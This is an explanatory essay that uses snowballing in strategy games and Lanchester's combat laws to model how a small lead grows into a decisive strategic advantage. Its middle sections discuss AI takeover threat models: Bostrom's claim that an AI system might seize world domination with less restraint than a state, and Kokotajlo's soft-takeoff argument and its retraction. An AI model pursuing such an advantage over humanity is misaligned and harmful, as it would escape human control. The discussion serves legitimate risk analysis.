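# Snowballing in strategy games as a model of runaway AI advantage

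## What are feedback loops in games, and what is a decisive strategic advantage?

In strategy games, snowballing is the growth of a small lead into a large one. A player who captures an extra gold mine can pay for more soldiers, the soldiers can capture the next mine, and after enough rounds the other players can no longer realistically catch up. Game designers explain this pattern as positive feedback, a concept they borrowed from engineering. Some writers on artificial intelligence fear that a company, a state or an AI system could similarly use a slight lead to get further ahead, until no one could resist it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls that end point a decisive strategic advantage.

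### Feedback, from thermostats to games

The vocabulary of feedback comes from cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in a 1948 book. The usual example is a thermostat wired to an air conditioner. *Games as Cybernetic Systems*, a chapter of Katie Salen and Eric Zimmerman's game-design textbook *Rules of Play*, divides the device into three parts. A sensor (the thermometer) measures the room's temperature, a comparator checks the reading against the chosen temperature, and an activator (the air conditioner) cools the room only when the reading is too high. This keeps the temperature near the chosen level. It is an example of negative feedback, in which a change in one direction triggers a push in the other.

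If the wiring were reversed, the air conditioner would run only when the room was already colder than the chosen temperature. It would make the room even colder, which would keep the machine running. This is positive feedback, where a change triggers more of the same change.

A positive feedback loop strengthens its own effect on each pass, whether that helps or hurts the player. Chemeketa's *Feedback Loops*, a college course text, illustrates both cases with *The Guardian Legend*, an old Nintendo shooting game. In its bonus mode, players receive power-ups after each level in proportion to their score. A high score makes the next one easier to get, while a low score makes the next level harder, until the player can barely proceed.

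In 1999 the game designer Marc LeBlanc applied the scheme to games in a talk at the Game Developers Conference. As Salen and Zimmerman report it, his model has four parts. The game state is the condition of the game at a given moment, which in chess means the position on the board, the captured pieces and whose turn it is. The scoring function measures some aspect of that state, as the thermometer does. The controller determines from that measurement whether to act. The game mechanical bias is the activator, an event or rule that takes effect when the controller triggers it. The players' skill affects the game state but is not part of it, so the model can show how a set of rules affects whoever is ahead, but not who was likely to get ahead in the first place.

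### Two kinds of basketball

LeBlanc illustrated the model by adding one rule to basketball. In Positive Feedback Basketball, the winning team may field an extra player for every N points of its lead. In Negative Feedback Basketball, the losing team gets the extra players instead. Salen and Zimmerman use N = 5, so the number of extra players is the margin divided by five, rounded down. They also mention versions that remove players, the harshest of which takes one from the losing team for every five points it is behind.

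| Margin in points | Positive: leader v trailer | Negative: leader v trailer | Positive, by removal: leader v trailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 5 v 5 | 5 v 5 | 5 v 5 |
| 5–9 | 6 v 5 | 5 v 6 | 5 v 4 |
| 10–14 | 7 v 5 | 5 v 7 | 5 v 3 |
| 25–29 | 10 v 5 | 5 v 10 | 5 v 0 |

Suppose Team A leads 12–8. The margin is four, so neither team gains a player in any version. Team A scores again, the margin reaches six, and under the positive rule it gets a sixth player. Six players score more easily than five, so the margin passes ten and a seventh joins them. Eventually Team A's players fill the court and it wins by a wide margin. Under the negative rule, the sixth player goes to Team B, helps it close the gap, and leaves as soon as the deficit falls below five. Both teams keep scoring, but the margin stays near zero, so most matches would finish close.

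The scoring function here is the margin, the controller is the check against multiples of five, and the mechanical bias is the extra player. Ordinary basketball has a scoring function but no controller or mechanical bias.

Two of LeBlanc's rules are that positive feedback destabilises a game and negative feedback stabilises it. With positive feedback, a five-point lead tends to become a ten-point lead, while with negative feedback it tends to shrink.

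Positive feedback can also end a game, which designers often want, while negative feedback can prolong it. Salen and Zimmerman give the example of *Warcraft II*, a real-time strategy game, in which players all act at once instead of taking turns. Evenly matched players could fight on indefinitely. But resources pay for units that gather more resources, so a player who seizes a rich gold mine from a rival can turn that one success into a victory.

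The most important rule for snowballing is that positive feedback magnifies early successes, while negative feedback magnifies late ones. In Positive Feedback Basketball, a five-point run in the second minute gives a team an extra player who may stay for the rest of the match, but after the same run in the last minute, the extra player has no time to do anything. LeBlanc also warned that loops can emerge from a game's rules by accident, so a designer has to look for them.

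These rules of thumb from design practice describe tendencies. Salen and Zimmerman themselves point out that skilful tactics in *Warcraft II* can defeat a richer opponent, and that every player in that game is running the same kind of loop. A player's growth gives them no lead if the others are growing just as fast.

### When the score is also the means of play

The game designer David Sirlin describes two kinds of feedback in *Slippery Slope and Perpetual Comeback*. A game has slippery slope if falling behind makes a player fall further behind. In chess, losing a few pieces often leads to further losses, whereas being 20 points down in basketball doesn't itself put a team further behind. A game has perpetual comeback if being behind brings some advantage, as in the racing game *Mario Kart*, where the drivers at the back pick up the strongest items. Sirlin prefers these names to "positive"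 and "negative" feedback because people easily confuse the two.

Sirlin's answer is that the score in basketball doesn't affect play. A team has the same players, the same court and the same chance of making its next basket whether it is 20 points ahead or 20 points behind. In chess the nearest thing to a score is the pieces, which players also use to attack and defend. Losing a piece therefore brings a player closer to defeat and also makes defeat harder to avoid. Sirlin observes that a chess game is often decided many moves before checkmate, which is why good players resign so much.

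*StarCraft*, another real-time strategy game, has a steeper slope. Sirlin imagines an early raid in which both sides lose about the same value of soldiers, but the defender also loses one worker. In a game with a separate score this might amount to being one point down. In *StarCraft* workers gather the minerals that pay for everything else, more workers included, and income grows almost exponentially. One missing worker in the opening can be a crippling loss. (How fast such a gap widens is a matter of arithmetic, and it depends on the growth rates.)

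The Chemeketa course text lists basketball among games with negative feedback because the ball goes to the other side after a basket. This is consistent with Sirlin's claim about leads, since the rule depends only on who scored last, not on the margin. A team that is 20 points ahead gets the ball back after conceding, just as a team that is 20 behind does.

Sirlin wants designers to keep some slippery slope, because he thinks a game without any would feel like a string of unconnected decisions. In the fighting game *Street Fighter*, a knocked-down character is briefly at a disadvantage, then gets up with every move restored, and nobody can be doubly knocked down. He calls this limited slippery slope, because the disadvantage is capped and temporary. He objects to the permanent kind that compounds until the end, because it settles the result early and makes the rest of the match futile to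 play or watch.

The permanent kind is especially strong in 4X games. The games writer Alan Emrich coined the name, short for explore, expand, exploit and exterminate, in a 1993 preview of the space-empire game *Master of Orion*. A player in a 4X game scouts an unknown map, founds settlements, draws resources from them, and tries to outlast or eliminate rival empires. Sid Meier's *Civilization* is the best-known example. Research is central to the genre because better technology improves armies and production, and a single game can last hundreds of turns. Conquest is usually only one way to win. In *Civilization*, a player can also win by being the first to send a spacecraft to another planet.

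In a 4X game, almost everything that measures success also produces more of it. A city makes an empire larger and produces resources to build the next one. According to Chemeketa, one player is usually so far ahead by the time serious fighting begins that the war is hardly a contest. This is a teacher's generalisation without match data, but it describes the experience that makes people think of 4X games when they hear about AI races.

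### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than any human. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) reproduces his definition: an agent has a decisive strategic advantage when it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Being first in the market or having the strongest army is far from enough.

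The threshold for a decisive strategic advantage also changes over time. The EA Forum reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might be far from enough today. The entry also distinguishes domination from destruction. A state that can destroy its rivals, but cannot stop them from destroying it in return, can threaten them without being able to rule them.

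The definition covers what the holder could do, whether or not the holder does it. In their model of how an AI catastrophe might unfold, Barrett and Baum separate gaining the advantage from using it. An AI system gains the advantage over humanity in one step and uses it to cause a catastrophe in another. For the purposes of the model, Barrett and Baum assume that gaining the advantage is not itself a catastrophe.

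The American monopoly on atomic weapons from 1945 to 1949 is the standard example of an advantage that its holder did not use. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, describes the choice as either striking while the Soviet Union had no bomb or giving up the advantage. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured striking, but the United States did not strike.

Dominating the world would have been harder than destroying cities, and it is unclear whether the United States could have done it. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant thought that a ruthless America might have managed it. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its army, territory and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that it might have responded to losing a few cities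 by sending its troops across the rest of Europe. This reply is strong, at least for the first year or two, when there were only a few bombs.

Bostrom thinks an AI system might show less restraint than a government in seizing a decisive strategic advantage. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports his reasoning that people hesitate to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, and that neither this hesitation nor many of the other things that hold humans back would apply to a machine.

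In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale argues that a weapon its owner would never use can hardly count as decisive. His example is an engineered disease that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few, which a terrorist group might be willing to use but a democracy would not. He therefore requires "plausible political will" as well as ability. This makes sense for ranking threats, but it makes the advantage depend on a guess about motives, which can change with an election or a coup while the capability stays the same. Bostrom's wording, which requires only ability, is better suited to asking whether a lead has grown too large to resist.

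*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines a decisive strategic advantage in more game-like terms, as having "effective countermeasures against all possible moves by the opponents". This is like a chess position in which one player has an answer to every reply. The definition doesn't quite match Bostrom's idea, because a country with perfect defences and no means of attack would meet it without dominating anyone.

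A state, a company or an AI system could hold a decisive strategic advantage. Most policy writing focuses on states. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a nation that races to build superintelligence in the hope of a military lead large enough to take over the world. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that such a state could use its lead to shut down every other AI programme, by threat or by force. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also considers a company whose AI systems can fully replace human workers, which might give it an economic lead that it could convert into lasting control. In Barrett and Baum's model, the AI system itself holds the advantage. These cases can be hard to tell apart, because a government may believe it holds a decisive advantage when an advanced system with its own goals actually holds it.

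Positive feedback is a way for a lead to grow, while a decisive strategic advantage is a lead that has reached a certain size. Either can exist without the other. Two *Warcraft II* players can compound their gains at the same rate for an hour without either pulling ahead, and a state might gain a decisive advantage from a single invention, without a feedback loop. Bostrom links the two through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's book, restates his claim that a system that undergoes such an explosion is likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

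Grace asked her reading group what makes intelligence different from money. Money also makes more money, yet investors expect steady exponential growth, not an explosion. One participant answered that improving one's own mind is an entirely new kind of investment, and that modern economic growth would look explosive to someone from a premodern society. A game designer could investigate a similar question about a game by reading the rules and playing a few hundred matches, but nobody has the rules for AI. It is an open question whether knowing how leads behave in *StarCraft* or *Civilization* helps anyone judge how an AI lead would behave.

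## When does a small lead become too large to overtake?

Whether a lead is growing can depend on how it is measured. Suppose one player in a strategy game owns 110 factories and another owns 100. The gap is 10 factories, the ratio is 1.1, and the time lead is how long the second player needs to reach 110 factories. As the game goes on, the gap can widen while the ratio shrinks and the time lead stays the same.

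### Three growth laws

A single equation covers the main cases:

dx/dt = k·x^p

Here x is what a player owns, dx/dt is how fast it grows, k sets the general pace, and p sets how strongly growth depends on size. With p = 1, a player who is twice as large grows twice as fast, as with compound interest. With p below 1, doubling in size less than doubles the growth speed, perhaps because an empire settles the best land first. With p above 1, doubling in size more than doubles the growth speed, perhaps because a larger empire also has better technology and produces more per city. The percentage growth rate then rises as the empire grows, which is called superexponential growth.

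Let two players start at 110 and 100 and follow the same law.

With p = 1/2 and k = 2, the square root of a player's holdings rises by exactly 1 each turn. Over 20 turns, the follower's square root goes from 10 to 30, so its holdings grow from 100 to 900. The leader's goes from 10.49 to 30.49, so its holdings grow from 110 to about 930. The gap triples, but the leader's percentage lead falls from 10% to about 3%.

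If two players start with 110 and 100 units and grow at a compound rate of 10% per turn (p = 1), they own about 740 and 673 after 20 turns. The gap has grown nearly sevenfold, but the ratio is still 1.1.

With p = 2 and k = 0.001, 1/x falls by 0.001 each turn. After nine turns it has fallen from 1/100 to 1/1,000 for the follower and from 1/110 to 1/11,000 for the leader, so the follower owns 1,000 and the leader owns 11,000. The early turns show little sign of this gap. At the start the leader grows at 11% a turn and the follower at 10%, and after five turns they own 244 and 200. After eight turns they own 917 and 500, and most of the gap opens in the ninth.

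| | p = 1/2, after 20 turns | p = 1, after 20 turns | p = 2, after 9 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 930 | 740 | 11,000 |
| Follower | 900 | 673 | 1,000 |
| Gap (10 at the start) | 30 | 67 | 10,000 |
| Ratio (1.1 at the start) | 1.03 | 1.1 | 11 |
| Time lead, in turns | 0.49 | 1 | 0.91 |

If the p = 2 players kept growing according to the formula, the leader would become infinitely rich shortly after turn 9 and the follower at turn 10. Real wealth is finite, so the formula can only describe a limited period before land, fuel or something else runs out. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same p = 2 formula to national economies.

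### Why the time lead stays constant

At 10% growth, the follower needs one turn to get from 100 to 110, which is where the leader started. Since both grow by the same rule, the follower will always be one turn behind.

In general, the time a player needs to grow from size a to size b is the integral of dx/(k·x^p) from a to b. The follower's time to reach size X is therefore the integral from 100 to X, and the leader's is the integral from 110 to X. The difference is the integral from 100 to 110, which doesn't depend on X, so the follower reaches every size the same number of turns after the leader. For the three laws above, this delay is 0.49 turns, 1 turn and 0.91 turns.

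The proof works for any formula in which a player's growth depends only on that player's size. It stops working if growth also depends on the date or on the other player, as it does when players trade, copy each other or fight.

The leader is always ahead by whatever a player gains during the delay, and that amount can change over the game. With p = 1/2, the percentage growth rate falls from 20% a turn at the start to under 7% by turn 20, so a half-turn delay then puts the leader only about 3% ahead. With p = 1, a one-turn delay always puts the leader 10% ahead. With p = 2, the leader's holdings grow elevenfold in the last 0.91 turns before turn 9.

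The laws differ in how large a loss would eventually bring the leader level with the follower. At the start, the leader would have to lose 9% of its holdings under any of the laws. By the end, a 3% loss would be enough with p = 1/2, while with p = 1 it would still take 9%. With p = 2, the leader could lose 90% of its holdings and still be ahead.

A follower who plays better, and so has a higher k, might also catch up. With p = 1 or less, any lasting advantage in k is eventually enough. For example, if the leader grows at 10% a turn and the follower at 10.5%, the follower draws level after 21 turns. With p = 2, the follower can overtake only if the ratio of their k to the leader's is greater than the current ratio of the leader's size to theirs. The follower's k must therefore be more than 10% higher than the leader's at the start, more than 83% higher after eight turns, and more than eleven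 times as high after nine. In this model, a small lead can become too large for a better player to overtake only if p is greater than 1.

### Kokotajlo's argument about gradual AI progress

An argument about AI in 2019 centred on the value of a time lead. Some people thought a decisive strategic advantage was plausible only if AI improved in a sudden jump. In a soft takeoff, where progress speeds up gradually across many projects, they expected the leader's rivals to stay close behind and combine against it if necessary. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had described such a future as like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

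In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture but argued that it left at least a 30% chance of a single project gaining the ability to take over the world. He later became the lead author of the AI 2027 scenario.

He started from military history, claiming that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world as it had been 30 years earlier. Ironclad steamships had made the best warships of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were soon obsolete themselves. Fighter planes could keep shooting down planes 30 years older until they ran out of ammunition. He guessed that if the whole of Germany in 1939 had been moved back to 1910, it would have had about a 90% chance of beating everyone else combined. No country ever got 30 years ahead of all the others, but he thought that one that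 did could have taken over.

He then reasoned that if progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead used to be. A lead of that length seemed possible for an AI project.

Kokotajlo used a toy model to answer the obvious objection that one project would have to out-invent the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project can publish its innovations or keep them secret, and it can use its own secrets as well as everything public. If the world has published 1,000 innovations, and the leader has 60 secret ones and its nearest rival 50, the leader has 1,060 to work with and the rival 1,050. The leader is ahead although it invented only a small part of what it uses, and its lead grows if it keeps adding secrets faster than the rival does. Kokotajlo also argued that leaks would not speed up as much as research, and that investors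 or governments could support a project for several years while it sold nothing.

In his illustrative scenario, the leading project starts a year ahead and loses half of that lead. He valued the remaining six months at 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but his own multiplier of 10 to 100 gives only 5 to 50 years. The lower end is well short of the 30 years he started with.

### The flaw he found

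When LessWrong, the forum where the post had appeared, later reviewed its best posts from 2019, Kokotajlo recommended leaving his out. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in clock time.

He used the example of two cars on a motorway ramp, one a little behind the other. Both speed up in the same way as they join the motorway, so the distance between them grows, but the second car still passes each point the same number of seconds after the first. This is the same constant time lead, with distance standing for ideas. If AI projects were like these cars, each driven only by its own engine, a three-year lead would last through the takeoff and become increasingly valuable, which would support the 2019 argument.

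But projects also use public research. Kokotajlo supposed that the leader produces 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from this research. This is like a strong wind supplying 90% of the front car's acceleration and pushing the rear car just as hard. The distance between the cars grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks greatly.

Suppose the world produces 10 ideas a year and the leader has 30 that nobody else has, which puts it three years ahead. Progress then speeds up tenfold, to 100 ideas a year, almost all of them public, and the leader's private stock grows to 33. Although it has more private ideas than before, it is now only about four months ahead, because the world produces 33 ideas in that time. To remain three years ahead, it would need 300 private ideas. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as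 it would have been to turn a three-year lead into a 30-year one in the 20th century.

He also considered the reply that power might depend on the lead in ideas, not clock time, which he thought was possible, and he called his original model "a bit janky". The reply doesn't help much, because the leader in the example is about a ninth of the way to a decisive lead by either measure. If a 30-year lead at 10 ideas a year used to be decisive, the threshold was 300 ideas, and the leader has 33. Measured in time, it has four months of the three years it needs.

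Whether a time lead lasts depends mainly on the share of the leader's progress that it makes itself. If that share is 10%, the lead gradually shrinks, because most of the progress comes from outside and rivals can use it too. If a project's own AI systems did nearly all of its research, and it kept the results secret, there would be little shared progress and the lead could last.

### What he kept and what others disputed

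Kokotajlo withdrew the argument but not the claim in the title. One commenter on the review thought he was being too hard on himself, because a better account of how leads last would only adjust the time margins. Kokotajlo agreed that a soft takeoff could still lead to a decisive strategic advantage, but he thought the reasoning now counted against one, since time leads shrink faster the more widely progress is shared. He seems right. The claim in the title is only that such an advantage is possible, while the 30% estimate depended on the reasoning he had given up.

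A commenter on the original post also pointed out that the 30 years came from great powers, which were already a sizeable fraction of the world. A project spending a billion dollars a year is about one hundred-thousandth of the world economy and would have to double about 17 times to match it. Kokotajlo, who admitted that he hadn't checked his figures, replied that Hernán Cortés had started with an even smaller share of Mexico's people and wealth and ruled the country three years later. The example shows that income is a poor measure of the power to conquer, but not that 30 years is the right lead for a small organisation.

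Another commenter doubted that Germany in 1939 could have conquered the Europe of 1910, because its tanks would have run out of fuel and the industry of 1910 could not have supplied more. The same commenter said that the United States invaded Afghanistan with roughly a 30-year advantage in weapons and still failed politically. Someone else argued that a new warship design never gave a country much of an advantage for long, because every country with suitable shipyards switched to it and the race began again.

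Christiano objected that a project that hoards its technology should fall behind, because projects that sell theirs earn money to buy more computing power. Kokotajlo answered that investors could cover the difference for a few years. He later accepted that in a fast-growing economy, the people who could afford to fund the leading project one year might be relatively poor the next. A government could avoid this problem by taxing the growing economy to pay for a secret project, and he and Christiano thought a state was more likely than a company to pull far enough ahead.

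Kokotajlo was still converting clock time into industrial-era years in 2025, when he estimated in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* that a six-month lead at 100 times normal speed would be like a military lead of about 50 years. Whether a country could keep such a lead depends on whether copying speeds up along with invention. Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson, who wrote the essay, disagreed about whether it would.

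### How a lead becomes a victory

A player who owns 10% more than a rival hasn't won yet. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published the best-known model of how a larger force turns its advantage into victory.

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives the derivation. R red fighters meet G green ones. Each red fighter puts r enemies out of action per unit of time, and each green fighter g, so

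dR/dt = −g·G and dG/dt = −r·R.

Multiplying the first equation by r·R and the second by g·G makes both right-hand sides −r·g·R·G. The left-hand sides are therefore equal, so r·R² − g·G² stays constant throughout the battle. This is Lanchester's square law. A force's fighting strength is its effectiveness per fighter times the square of its numbers.

If 110 fighters meet 100 equally good ones, the constant is 110² − 100², or 2,100. When the last of the 100 falls, the larger army has √2,100, or about 46, fighters left. With a 10% advantage in numbers, it has destroyed the whole opposing army and kept 42% of its own fighters.

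The battle is a positive feedback loop. The smaller side loses fighters faster, so its fire weakens and the larger side's losses slow. When the smaller side is down to 50 fighters, the larger side still has 68. By the time the smaller side has 20 left, the larger side has 50, and the ratio between them has grown from 1.1 to 2.5.

The law squares numbers but not quality, so better fighters only partly make up for being outnumbered. The 100 would have to be 21% more effective to fight the 110 to a draw. In MacKay's example, a force with three times the effectiveness loses to one with twice the numbers.

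The smaller force can win, however, if it fights the two halves of the larger force one after the other. In MacKay's example, it beats both halves and still has 58% of its fighters. The same arithmetic applies to coalitions. A player with 110 fighters would lose to two rivals with 60 each if they attacked together, and the rivals would have about 48 left between them. If the player can fight them one at a time, it beats both and has 70 left.

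### When the square law applies

The law assumes that every fighter on both sides can take part from the start and can aim at a particular enemy. It also ignores terrain, retreat and chance. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) adds that the model describes two isolated forces without reinforcements, and that the larger force keeps its advantage only if each side's effectiveness stays constant.

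A lead in numbers matters much less without aimed fire. Lanchester thought that in ancient hand-to-hand combat, a force's strength grew only in proportion to its numbers. The same holds for artillery that fires blindly into an area, since a thinner force is harder to hit. Under this linear law, the 110 would beat the 100 with only 10 survivors. MacKay shows that a small force with much better weapons can do better than the square law predicts, at least early in a battle, because its enemies are so numerous that it always has a target.

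MacKay reports that Lanchester's equations do not fit the battles of Iwo Jima, the Ardennes and Kursk very well, and that the best exponents differ enormously from battle to battle. He cites one analysis of a range of battles that produced exponents under which about two of the 110 would survive, instead of 46. The square law is therefore a poor basis for predicting a war, though it is a better guide to a strategy game in which the program gives each soldier a fixed strength and armies meet on open ground.

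### Capturing the loser's resources

Even in such a game, winning a battle can leave the winner exposed to a third player. Suppose Anna has 110 soldiers, while Ben and Carl have 100 each. Anna destroys Ben's army and has 46 soldiers left. If she gains nothing else from the victory, Carl can attack with his 100 and win easily.

Now suppose that Anna also takes over Ben's factories. Her own factories build 11 soldiers a turn, and Ben's and Carl's build 10 each, so Anna gets 21 a turn and Carl gets 10. Carl will still have more soldiers for the next few turns, so he should attack at once. After five turns Anna has 151 soldiers to his 150, and after ten she has 256 to his 200. If they fight then, she will have about 160 survivors under the square law. Her advantage has grown from 10% at the start to 28%, and it is still growing.

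Conquest also changes the time lead, which cannot change while each player grows alone. If Anna's economy is 110, Ben's and Carl's are 100 each, and all three grow at 10% a turn, Anna starts one turn ahead of Carl. If she then conquers Ben and adds his economy to her own, she has 210, which Carl would need almost eight turns to reach.

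## How does a strategy game turn an early lead into a certain win?

In a 4X game, a lead grows through ordinary purchases. *Civilization VI* (Firaxis, 2016) is a useful example because players have written down most of its numbers. The map is made of hexagonal tiles, and each player begins with a settler, a unit that turns into a city. Each of a city's citizens works one nearby tile and collects what it yields, mainly food and production, the labour that builds things.

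### Four loops in *Civilization VI*

Each citizen eats 2 food per turn, and any surplus counts towards the next citizen. According to the player-maintained Civilization Wiki, a city needs 15 food to get its second citizen, 24 for its third and 33 for its fourth. In general, a city with n citizens needs 15 + 8(n − 1) + (n − 1)^1.5 food to grow, according to JNR13's forum post *Population growth formula*. The new citizen works another tile, which produces more food for further growth. The rising food requirement slows this loop down, and so does a lack of housing. A city grows at half speed when it is one citizen below its housing limit and at a quarter of normal speed when it reaches the limit, according to *Growth*, an entry in the Civilopedia, the game's built-in encyclopedia.

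A player can get around the rising food requirement for each new citizen by founding another city. A settler takes 80 production to build or 320 gold to buy, according to Civilopedia's *Settler*, and the city that builds it loses one citizen. Each settler also adds 30 to the production needed for the next, as the forum user Cyrus of Persia reports. Founding a city is still an efficient way to get more citizens. By the wiki's figures, a city of four citizens needs 242 food to grow to eight. If it builds a settler instead, it needs 33 food to replace the lost citizen and the new city needs 72 to reach four, so the player gets eight citizens with 105 food.

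*Settlers vs food*, a thread on a players' forum, opens with the same argument, using slightly different numbers, and concludes that this is the main reason the game rewards rapid expansion. One player correctly objected that a large city gathers food faster than a small one, so food totals alone are an incomplete measure, but agreed that a new city soon makes up for the resources used to found it.

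Each citizen also produces half a point of science per turn, which goes toward researching technologies. Many technologies improve what the empire already has. A mine adds 1 production to its tile at first, 2 once its owner knows Apprenticeship, and 3 with Industrialization, according to the Civilization Wiki. Apprenticeship takes the same amount of science however many mines a player owns, so an empire with 20 mines gains twice as much from it as an empire with 10. The larger empire usually learns it sooner as well. Buildings speed up research further. According to CivFanatics' *Civilization VI*, a players' list of buildings, a university takes 225 production to build and yields 4 science a turn, as much as eight citizens produce.

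Each new citizen or settler takes more resources than the last, which makes growth slower than compound interest, while technologies that improve every mine at once can make it faster. Which effect is stronger depends on the map and the stage of the game.

Finally, a player can use production to train soldiers and capture other players' cities. A city loses about a quarter of its population when it falls, so a city of 12 citizens still has nine. A new city would need 403 food to grow from one citizen to nine, which takes about 100 turns with a surplus of 4 food a turn. The conqueror gets those nine citizens at once, without having to produce a settler, and the rival loses all 12.

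| Loop | How it works | Where the gain comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Food → citizens → more tiles worked → food | Internal growth |
| Settlement | Production → settlers → new cities → production | Internal growth while land is free, rivals once it is scarce |
| Technology | Science → technologies and buildings → production and science | Internal growth |
| Conquest | Production → soldiers → captured cities → production | Rivals |

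### A settler built ten turns earlier

Suppose Anna and Ben have identical capitals, each with four citizens and 8 production a turn. On turn 16, both decide to build a settler and 80 production's worth of soldiers. Anna builds the settler first. It walks for four turns and founds her second city on turn 30. Ben builds the soldiers first and founds his second city on turn 40.

Following the effect to turn 80 requires some assumptions. The centre of each new city yields 2 food and 1 production, and every tile its citizens work yields 2 food and 2 production, like a mined hill in grassland. Each citizen eats the 2 food from its tile, so the city has a surplus of 2 food a turn from its centre. It has its second citizen 8 turns after founding, its third after 20 and its fourth after 36. Cities have enough housing for this growth and enough entertainment to keep citizens content. The capitals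 build no more settlers, nobody learns a relevant technology, and nobody attacks.

Suppose first that the new cities never build settlers of their own. On turn 80, Anna's second city and Ben's each have four citizens and make 9 production a turn. Anna's has made 322 production since its founding, 90 more than Ben's 232. But her capital made 20 less because it had one citizen fewer for ten turns. Her net lead is therefore 70, and her next settler needs 110 production.

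The result is different if the second cities spend all their production on more settlers. Anna's second city finishes a settler on turn 54 and another on turn 76, and she uses them to found her third city on turn 58 and her fourth on turn 80. Ben's second city finishes each of its settlers ten turns later, so he founds his third city on turn 68 and his fourth on turn 90.

| On turn 80, not counting the capital | Anna | Ben |
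|---|---|---|
| Cities | 3 | 2 |
| Citizens | 7 | 5 |
| Production per turn | 17 | 12 |
| Science per turn | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Anna's new cities now produce about 40% more than Ben's, but she is still exactly ten turns ahead, as she was on turn 30. A lead in time stays constant when players grow separately, so Ben's new cities on turn 90 will look just like Anna's on turn 80.

Now suppose the map has room for only one more good city. Anna's settler takes the site on turn 80, ten turns before Ben's arrives. Her ten-turn lead has become a lead of one city, and Ben can no longer catch up by waiting. He would have to settle worse land or take a city from her.

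Ben had a better chance to do that earlier, during the about 14 turns when he had an army and Anna didn't. His soldiers were ready on turn 26. Hers were ready only on about turn 40, because she built them second, in a capital that had just lost a citizen.

### Growing, defending and attacking early

Players of real-time games such as *Warcraft II* and *StarCraft* face this choice within the first few minutes, when they must divide their resources between workers and soldiers. A new soldier can fight at once, but a new worker has to gather for a while to replace the resources spent on it.

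An example with invented numbers shows how long the danger lasts. Workers and soldiers cost 50 minerals each, and every worker gathers 10 minerals a turn, so a worker pays for itself in five turns. Both players start with ten workers. Ben buys only soldiers. Anna buys only workers for three turns, which brings her to 17, and then buys only soldiers.

| End of turn | Anna's soldiers | Ben's soldiers |
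|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 7 | 13 | 14 |
| 8 | 17 | 16 |
| 15 | 41 | 30 |

Anna has the smaller army until turn 8. If the armies met on turn 4, Ben's eight soldiers would destroy her three and lose less than one of their own under Lanchester's square law. By turn 15, her 41 soldiers would beat his 30, and about 28 of hers would survive. Building workers therefore helps Anna only if she survives until turn 8.

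Distance protects Anna for part of that time. If the march to her base takes two turns, the eight soldiers Ben has on turn 4 arrive on turn 6 and meet ten defenders. The six he has on turn 3 would meet seven. To win, he has to send his first four soldiers on turn 2, so that they arrive when she has only three. Even this attack fails if Anna sees it coming and buys soldiers instead of workers on turn 3, because she would then have six soldiers on turn 4.

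If Ben's attack fails, he falls behind, because he still has ten workers and Anna has at least 14. A third player who spent the opening on fortifications would be safe from Ben, but would fall behind Anna if nobody attacked. An early attack therefore beats unprotected growth, a good defence beats an early attack, and growth beats defence when no attack comes. Good players send scouts to learn which strategy the opponent has chosen.

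Players of *Civilization* face similar risks over a longer period. Maher (2018), in *The Game of Everything, Part 2*, a history and close reading of the first *Civilization* from 1991, explains that the first city makes 2 production a turn and needs five turns to build a militia, the weakest soldiers in the game. A player will want to send the militia exploring, but Maher advises keeping it at home until a second one is ready, because the game is over if a rival or barbarians find the player's only city undefended. The Civilization Wiki calls that game's settlers "essential, expensive, and defenseless". For *Civilization VI*, the advice in *Sluggish starts*, a forum thread for struggling players, is not to build a settler at all if the surroundings are unsafe, since it would only sit in the capital.

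A successful early attack can start a snowball. Maher writes that soon after the first *Civilization* came out, some players found they could stop their research at the wheel and the trireme (an ancient warship), keep building chariots, and conquer the world by 1000 BC. Each captured city could build more chariots. The designers, Sid Meier and Bruce Shelley, released patches to make this harder.

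Ernest Adams points out in *Designer's Notebook* (2002) that real-time games usually don't let a player take over enemy units or factories, because the match would end too quickly. He compares chess with its Japanese relative shogi, in which a player can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. Capturing a piece is worth more in shogi, so the positive feedback is stronger. Conquest in *Civilization* is closer to a capture in shogi, while a raid in *Warcraft II* is closer to one in chess, since it destroys the rival's workers and buildings, though it may also free a gold mine.

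Adams also complained that too many real-time games rewarded production over strategic skill. This fits Anna's position after turn 8, when she can win simply by having more soldiers. The most important decisions come before then, while both armies are small and neither player knows what the other is building.

### When the result is settled

Adams plots a two-player game on what he calls a balance graph. Time runs from left to right, and the height of the line shows who is ahead, usually measured by the difference in points. The line is above zero when player A leads and below zero when player B leads. Dotted lines at the top and bottom mark the lead each player needs to win.

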